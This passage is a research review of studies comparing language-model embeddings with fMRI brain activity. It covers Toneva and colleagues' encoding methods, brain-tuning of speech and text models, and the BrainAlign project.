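When Toneva and colleagues replaced the human ratings with BERT embeddings, predictions became significantly worse in several time windows. The embeddings of the nouns were a fairly good substitute, but those of the questions were not, especially in the window where the question mattered most. Toneva and colleagues suggest that the embeddings lacked everyday information about things like size. The embeddings were also longer than the lists of ratings, which may have led to more overfitting. The evidence for task effects therefore comes from an encoding model built on human judgements, and it shows the value of the regression method more than that of language models.

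### Whether two regions respond in the same way

The same embedding can predict activity in two brain regions that do different things, for example if one responds to grammar and the other to abstract words. Even the same property can have opposite effects. For example, a small light in the centre of two retinal cells' shared visual field can make one fire more and the other less. *Same Cause; Different Effects in the Brain* (Toneva, Williams and colleagues, 2022) developed two measures to tell such cases apart.

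The first, zone generalisation, trains an encoding model on one region and correlates its predictions with the activity of another. A high correlation means the two regions respond similarly to something in the embedding. The supra-word study had applied the same method to single voxels. It found two clusters in the posterior temporal lobe, and encoding models from only one of them also predicted activity in the anterior temporal lobe.

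An embedding may lack properties that matter to the brain, so the second measure, zone residuals, doesn't use one. For each person, Toneva and colleagues predict the first region's activity from the second's and keep the remainder. They then correlate these remainders between people who watched the same film. Random noise should differ from person to person, so whatever the remainders have in common must come from the film. A high correlation shows that the film affects the first region in a way that it doesn't affect the second.

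Together, the two measures can lead to four conclusions. The examples come from 90 people who watched about an hour of short clips and six who watched *Hidden Figures*. ELMo embeddings represent the speech.

| | Small zone residuals | Large zone residuals |
|---|---|---|
| **High generalisation** | Mostly the same response (left and right posterior temporal lobe) | Partly the same, with differences that ELMo misses (left anterior and posterior temporal lobe) |
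| **Low generalisation** | Partly the same, in ways that ELMo misses (two parts of the left inferior frontal gyrus) | Mostly different responses (left posterior temporal lobe and left angular gyrus) |

The result for the left temporal lobe fits the supra-word study, where the anterior and posterior parts shared some information but not all. Both studies used the *Hidden Figures* recordings, so this support isn't fully independent, but the 90 other viewers make it more convincing.

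Toneva and colleagues took the cut-offs between "low" and "high" from simulated data, and they acknowledge that real datasets may need their own. Zone residuals were also unstable with fewer than five people. Films contain pictures and music as well as speech, so if two regions differ in a way that ELMo misses, the cause may be something on the screen rather than the missing property of language that the paper assumes.

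### Later evidence on combined meaning

Later studies support the idea that the same regions handle words and their combinations, but differ on which regions stand out. In *Distributed Sensitivity to Syntax and Semantics throughout the Language Network*, Shain, Kean and colleagues scanned individuals with precise fMRI methods and found that language areas throughout the frontal and temporal lobes are sensitive to both sentence structure and meaning. This is consistent with finding combined meaning in an area thought to handle words, but makes it less likely that only the temporal lobes are involved.

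Ciapparelli, Marelli and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality in the semantic network*, came to a similar conclusion about the frontal lobe. They reanalysed fMRI recordings of 85 people reading two-word phrases such as "ski jacket", and compared simple ways of combining two word embeddings. They found combined meaning in the left inferior frontal gyrus, where Toneva's original analysis had not, and also in the middle of the left superior temporal sulcus. Multiplying the two embeddings number by number described the combined meaning best. Toneva's subtraction should preserve this kind of non-additive combination. But multiplication gives "dog house" and "house dog" the same result, so it can't fully explain how the brain combines words in sentences.

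In the preprint *When word order matters* (2025, revised 2026), Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki question whether transformers represent sentences as the brain does. They wrote 108 sentences in six groups, reusing many words within each group while changing who did what. For example, "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" has a counterpart in which the people and the equipment swap roles. Thirty people read the sentences in a powerful fMRI scanner.

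Fodor and colleagues used representational similarity analysis instead of an encoding model. They measured how similar each pair of sentences was in the brain recordings and in a model, and correlated the two sets of similarities. Over all 5,778 pairs, every model correlated positively with the brain, and transformers did about as well as a plain average of word embeddings. The two sentences in most pairs use different words, so a model can do well without capturing sentence structure.

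The results changed for the 918 pairs within the six groups. In the language areas, the average of word embeddings had a correlation of −0.204, meaning that sentences it treated as more similar tended to produce less similar brain activity. Five transformers averaged −0.045. Two models that represent sentence structure explicitly did better. One labels each word's role in the sentence and compares the roles separately, and it reached 0.070. The other represents the sentence as a graph and reached 0.047.

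Even the best of these correlations is small. People's own ratings of how similar the sentences were in meaning also had almost no correlation with the brain data, so it is hard to be sure that similarities in the brain data reflect meaning. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the rating task, which showed people many similar pairs side by side, may have biased the ratings. A reviewer of *When word order matters* also pointed out that the correlations with the structured models were strongest in the visual cortex, so the appearance of the sentences may have played a part.

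In reply to the reviews, Fodor and colleagues stress that their results "do not show that transformers fail to represent syntactic or semantic role information". Their method compares whole embeddings, in which information about single words may obscure information about structure. An encoding model can rely on only the numbers in an embedding that help predict brain activity. A transformer's embeddings can therefore predict activity in a language area even when the similarities between sentences in the embeddings are quite different from those in the brain.

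The preprint therefore does not contradict Toneva's fMRI result, which requires only that some part of the residual corresponds to brain activity. But it makes it harder to conclude from that result that the residual represents what a reader understands from a sentence. Toneva's subtraction removes much of the word information that may dominate the transformers' similarities, so it would be informative to apply it to the sentences with swapped roles. If the residuals matched the brain better than the full embeddings did, there would be more reason to call them combined meaning.

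## The research that followed the thesis

After a fellowship at Princeton, Toneva moved to the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Saarbrücken, Germany, in September 2022, according to Toneva's home page. The group Toneva leads there, Bridging AI and Neuroscience, has studied why language models predict brain activity and whether a model gets better at language when its brain alignment rises, two questions the thesis left open.

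### Why language models predict brain activity

A popular explanation for why language models align with brains is that both predict the next word. This is hard to test because a model that gets better at prediction usually gets better at other things too, such as grammar. Merlin and Toneva (2022) tried to separate these effects in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, using three small versions of GPT-2 and the fMRI recordings of the eight Harry Potter readers.

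They first shuffled the 20 words in the model's input. This keeps the same words but makes the next word harder to predict and removes any information that depends on word order, such as whether Harry throws the broom or the broom throws Harry. If shuffling lowers brain alignment, either change could be the cause.

To tell them apart, Merlin and Toneva trained each model further on part of the chapter, still with ordinary next-word prediction. They picked a version whose next-word prediction suffered about as much from shuffling as the original model's did. Then they compared how much brain alignment each model lost:

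remainder = (tuned − tuned and shuffled) − (original − original and shuffled)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that shuffling lowers the original model's score in some region from 0.10 to 0.07, a loss of 0.03, and the tuned model's from 0.12 to 0.07, a loss of 0.05. Shuffling reduces both models' next-word prediction by the same amount, so the tuned model's extra loss of 0.02 should come from something else, probably information about how the words combine.

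The remainder was positive in the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus for all three models, but Merlin and Toneva acknowledge that statistical significance is hard to reach with eight people who differ this much. The subtraction also assumes that brain alignment rises linearly with next-word prediction. The correlation between the two in their data was 0.61, so a linear relationship accounts for only about 37% of the variation.

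A simpler comparison in the same paper doesn't need this assumption. After tuning and shuffling, the model still predicted the next word better than the original model, but it predicted brain activity worse, so next-word prediction can't fully explain how well a model predicts brain activity. It may still matter a great deal for training, since all of these models learned language that way.

### Removing one property at a time

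In *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models*, Oota, Gupta and Toneva (2022) tested six linguistic properties that might matter besides next-word prediction, using fMRI recordings of 18 people listening to a story. They reused the subtraction from the supra-word study to remove one property, such as tense, from BERT's embeddings, and compared how well the embeddings predicted brain activity before and after the removal.

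To check that the removal worked, they trained a simple classifier to predict each property from the embeddings. The table shows its accuracy for layer 7. The last column gives the correlation across layers between the drop in this accuracy and the drop in whole-brain alignment.

| Property | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length (3 options) | 73% | 47% | 0.22 |
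| Depth of the sentence's grammatical tree (3 options) | 78% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Sequence of the sentence's main phrases (2 options) | 80% | 46% | 0.45 |
| Tense of the main verb (2 options) | 89% | 43% | 0.25 |
| Subject singular or plural (2 options) | 96% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Object singular or plural (2 options) | 95% | 48% | 0.26 |

Removing any of the six properties significantly lowered brain alignment in every layer. Removing a property with random values did not, so the subtraction itself did not cause the drop. Results for GPT-2 were similar.

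Oota and colleagues also wanted to explain why middle layers predict the brain best, as Toneva and Wehbe had found in 2019. They conclude that the two grammatical properties, tree depth and main phrases, contribute most to this pattern. Correlations of about 0.45 are moderate, so grammar is probably only part of the reason. In *Intermediate Layers of LLMs Align Best With the Brain*, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2025) suggest another reason, that middle layers balance short-range and long-range information.

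Oota and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting a property also removes anything that correlates with it in that story. A good deal of brain alignment remained after they had removed all six properties, so the list is far from complete.

### Text models and the auditory cortex

Some brain alignment comes from simple properties of the text or audio. The letter-counting example in Toneva's 2026 essay comes from Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*. They used brain recordings of six people who had both read and listened to the same radio stories. They subtracted properties such as the number of letters, the number of speech sounds and the strength of different sound frequencies from three text models and two speech models, which learn from audio.

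Without these properties, the text models could no longer predict activity in the early auditory cortex, but they still predicted activity almost as well in the areas that process language at a later stage. The speech models still predicted activity in the auditory cortex after the subtraction, but they lost all their predictive power in the later language areas.

This helps the thesis, because its conclusions about language areas rest on text models. But it is a problem for anyone who uses speech models to study how the brain understands meaning, because those models' success in language areas seems to come from the sound of the words.

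### Language models as model organisms

Toneva generalizes from such cases in the essay *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*. Neuroscientists traditionally build a computational model around a hypothesized mechanism and test whether it explains the data. Nobody designed the mechanisms inside a pretrained language model to explain the brain, and nobody fully knows what they are. Toneva therefore compares language models to mice and fruit flies, which biologists also did not design and have to study before they can learn anything general from them.

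In practice, researchers would locate a mechanism inside the model, disturb it and see whether the predictions of brain activity change, as Toneva's group did with word length and the auditory cortex. If a model resembles the brain too little to be useful, they can also train it further on brain recordings, which is called brain-tuning.

A mouse shares much of its biology with humans through common descent, which gives researchers some reason to expect similar mechanisms. The comparison between language models and animals is limited because the models lack this link, and Toneva notes that they reflect neither brain anatomy nor evolutionary pressures. A mechanism found in a language model is therefore a hypothesis about the brain that researchers still have to test in people. Toneva proposes using the models this way, to generate new hypotheses about the auditory cortex.

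### Model size and knowledge of grammar

In *From Language to Cognition*, a study from outside Toneva's group, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) found that language models resemble the brain more as they get better at language, but only up to a point. If the resemblance came from being good at language, it should keep growing as models improve. They tested eight models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns), each at 34 stages of training. They measured brain alignment on five datasets, none of which was the Harry Potter dataset.

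Larger models have longer embeddings, which give the regression more inputs and can raise the score by themselves. AlKhamissi and colleagues therefore selected the same number of units from every model, choosing those that responded most selectively to language. With this control, average alignment did not grow with model size, and it declined from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 fMRI studies, cites several in which larger models did better, but also one in which the advantage disappeared or reversed after a control for embedding length.

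Alignment also leveled off early in training, after rising steeply over about the first 8 billion of 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Scores on grammar tests followed a similar curve, while scores on tests of world knowledge and reasoning kept improving. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the brain's language network, a set of frontal and temporal areas that respond selectively to language, mainly handles linguistic form.

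This fits the importance of grammar in Oota, Gupta and Toneva's results. It also supports Merlin and Toneva, because the link between brain alignment and next-word prediction faded after about 2 billion tokens. But the evidence is a correlation over time, and many things about a model improve early in training and then level off. A check with a second model, SmolLM2, was also inconclusive because both measures changed little between 250 billion and 4 trillion tokens. Its brain alignment varied between 0.47 and 0.54, and its average score for knowledge and reasoning varied between 0.50 and 0.57.

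AlKhamissi and colleagues raise two further problems with relying on brain alignment. Models with random weights reached about half the alignment of trained models. On one dataset, the trained models' scores halved when the researchers tested them on new topics instead of new sentences about the same topics. The Harry Potter experiments always test on another part of the same chapter, with the same characters and plot, so their scores may also be inflated.

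The early plateau is the most important finding for Toneva's second question. If a model can keep getting better at reasoning while its match with the language network stays the same, raising that match may do little for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues expect a model's match with brain areas involved in logical reasoning to track its wider abilities more closely, but they say that suitable recordings don't exist yet.

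### Training on summaries

*Training language models to summarize narratives improves brain alignment* (Aw and Toneva, 2023) was the group's first study of training and brain alignment. It tested four language models on the Harry Potter recordings. The models had been trained to summarise long narratives, without any brain data, and they predicted brain activity better than the versions without this training. The gain was larger for character names than for other features of the story, which suggests that the models had learned something about who matters in a narrative.

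Their next-word prediction had not improved, so better word prediction can't explain the gain. Summarising may not explain it either, because extra training on stories might have a similar effect. Merlin and Toneva's tuned models, for example, became better at predicting brain activity after only next-word training on other parts of the chapter.

Aw and Toneva show that a harder language task can bring a model closer to the brain. This is the converse of the thesis's claim that brain recordings can improve a language model. Both claims could be true, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

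### Brain-tuning speech models

*Improving semantic understanding in speech language models via brain-tuning* (Moussa, Klakow and Toneva, 2025) returned to training models on brain recordings. Speech models were a sensible choice because Oota and colleagues had just shown their shortcomings. According to López-Cardona and colleagues, Moussa and colleagues trained three speech models (Wav2Vec2.0, HuBERT and Whisper) on fMRI recordings of people listening to podcast stories. Afterwards, the models predicted activity in the brain's meaning-related areas better and relied less on simple sound properties. They also did better on tasks involving meaning, without losing their ability to process speech.

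In a 2026 paper, Merlin and Toneva describe these as "the first substantial downstream benefits" of improving a speech model's brain alignment, meaning benefits on other tasks. Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe had described their 2019 fine-tuning of BERT only as harmless. One plausible reason for the difference is that BERT already represented a good deal of meaning, so the brain recordings had less to add.

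Moussa and Toneva then worked on making the method less dependent on individual listeners. In the essay, Toneva reports that brain-tuned models can predict the brain activity of new people hearing new stories, and that these predictions rely on more than word length. The step to new stories is more important than the step to new people, because the 2019 BERT model had already carried over to new readers, but all of them were reading the same chapter. According to a summary by López-Cardona and colleagues, Moussa and Toneva also found that brain-tuning gives the layers a clearer order. Early layers still represent sound, while late layers represent complex meaning and match the higher language areas.

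Results from other groups are less encouraging. López-Cardona and colleagues describe one study in which training on fMRI recordings of moral judgements did not consistently improve brain alignment or task performance, and another in which brain recordings gave multilingual text models only small, inconsistent gains. They consider the evidence for brain-tuning weaker than the evidence that larger models, or models trained on several kinds of input, match the brain better.

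### Making a model worse at predicting the brain

When a model improves after brain-tuning, any extra training might have helped just as much. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) addressed this by training models to predict brain activity badly while keeping them good at predicting words, then checking what else the models had lost.

The researchers used BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, along with brain recordings from the eight Harry Potter readers and from six people who read radio stories. They gave each model two outputs. One kept predicting words in the usual way. The other was trained to predict the brain recordings, with a gradient reversal layer between it and the rest of the network. Normally, training uses prediction errors to adjust the whole network so that the next prediction is better. The reversal layer flips this signal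 for the rest of the network, so the output learns to find brain-related information in the embeddings while the network learns to remove it.

Merlin and Toneva put the control models through the same procedure, with the same words, number of training steps and reversal, except that they shuffled the order of the brain images so that the images no longer matched the text. They compared a pair only if the two models predicted words about equally well and the control model was clearly better at predicting the brain. For BERT and Harry Potter, this was true for six of the eight readers.

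Merlin and Toneva then ran more than 200 tests of grammar, word forms, meaning, reasoning and discourse. Each test uses a small classifier to predict a linguistic property from the model's embeddings. They counted one model as better than another only when the difference was statistically significant over six runs.

Overall, the control models outperformed the brain-misaligned ones significantly more often than the reverse. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, the effect narrowly missed significance with Harry Potter (p = 0.055), and the results with the radio stories were inconsistent, because the training had removed less brain-related information. The differences within each field, such as grammar or meaning, were not significant when averaged over all models and datasets.

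This is much better evidence than the thesis had. The 2019 grammar tests gave mixed results and had no control with mismatched recordings. The new control rules out the ordinary effects of extra training, the Harry Potter text and the reversal procedure as explanations.

The control doesn't rule out every other explanation, because shuffled images have almost nothing to do with the text and so gave the control models little to unlearn. The misaligned models had to remove information that was in the text. Since activity in language areas depends on grammar and meaning, removing whatever predicts it will probably remove some grammar and meaning too. A fairer comparison might force the control models to unlearn some other property of the text that is equally easy to predict. Without that comparison, Merlin and Toneva's conclusion that brain alignment is "necessary" for linguistic competence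 seems too strong. The result shows that the information shared with the brain is useful, but a model can acquire it from text alone, as the original BERT did.

Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict the recordings better. These brain-tuned models beat the shuffled controls in every setting, with significant average gains for grammar and meaning. However, only the controls had gone through gradient reversal, so the two differed in more than the recordings. The brain-tuned models also did better than the original, untouched models in most settings, but not all. This comparison is closest to the thesis's claim, and it supports a modest version of it, that brain recordings can improve a text model but don't do so reliably.

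### BrainAlign and "human-aligned" AI

Toneva's next project, BrainAlign, is an attempt to do this on a larger scale. In September 2025 the European Research Council funded it with a Starting Grant of nearly 1.5 million euros over five years. The announcement on MPI-SWS's news page repeats the thesis's argument for learning directly from human brain recordings. It adds that recent progress in AI has come mostly from larger models, which need unrealistic amounts of data, computing power and energy.

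The project will train language models to reflect recordings of people who read and listen to large amounts of everyday language. According to MPI-SWS's job notice, *NeuroAI position*, the project aims to give models a more human-like understanding, particularly the ability to connect information over long stretches of text, and to use the resulting models as model organisms for the brain. Toneva plans a team of three postdoctoral researchers and two doctoral students.

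A shortage of data will be a problem. Toneva writes in the essay that tuning a large model takes more brain recordings than any single study usually provides, and one of the advertised jobs is to combine fMRI data from different people and experiments. It is also unclear whether much larger models would benefit. Llama, the largest model in the 2026 experiments, is far smaller than the leading systems of that year, and Merlin and Toneva had found in their earlier paper that tuning on a small text had less effect on larger models.

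The BrainAlign announcement helps explain the phrase "human-aligned" in The Transmitter's biography of Toneva. In BrainAlign, alignment means that the models' internal processing should closely reflect how the human brain understands language. The announcement lists human intent among the things that current systems struggle to understand, so the hope is that a more brain-like model would understand people better.

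Toneva used the word "alignment" in a similar sense in 2025, about a study of confusing program code. The study, by Toneva and colleagues at Saarland University, compared programmers' brain activity with a language model's uncertainty and found that both tended to rise at the same places in the code. Toneva called this "a step toward a better understanding of the alignment between humans and machines".

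In the 2026 paper, Merlin and Toneva mention other researchers' suggestion that brain-aligned models may be safer and more trustworthy. Merlin and Toneva's own experiments measure linguistic ability and do not test this suggestion.
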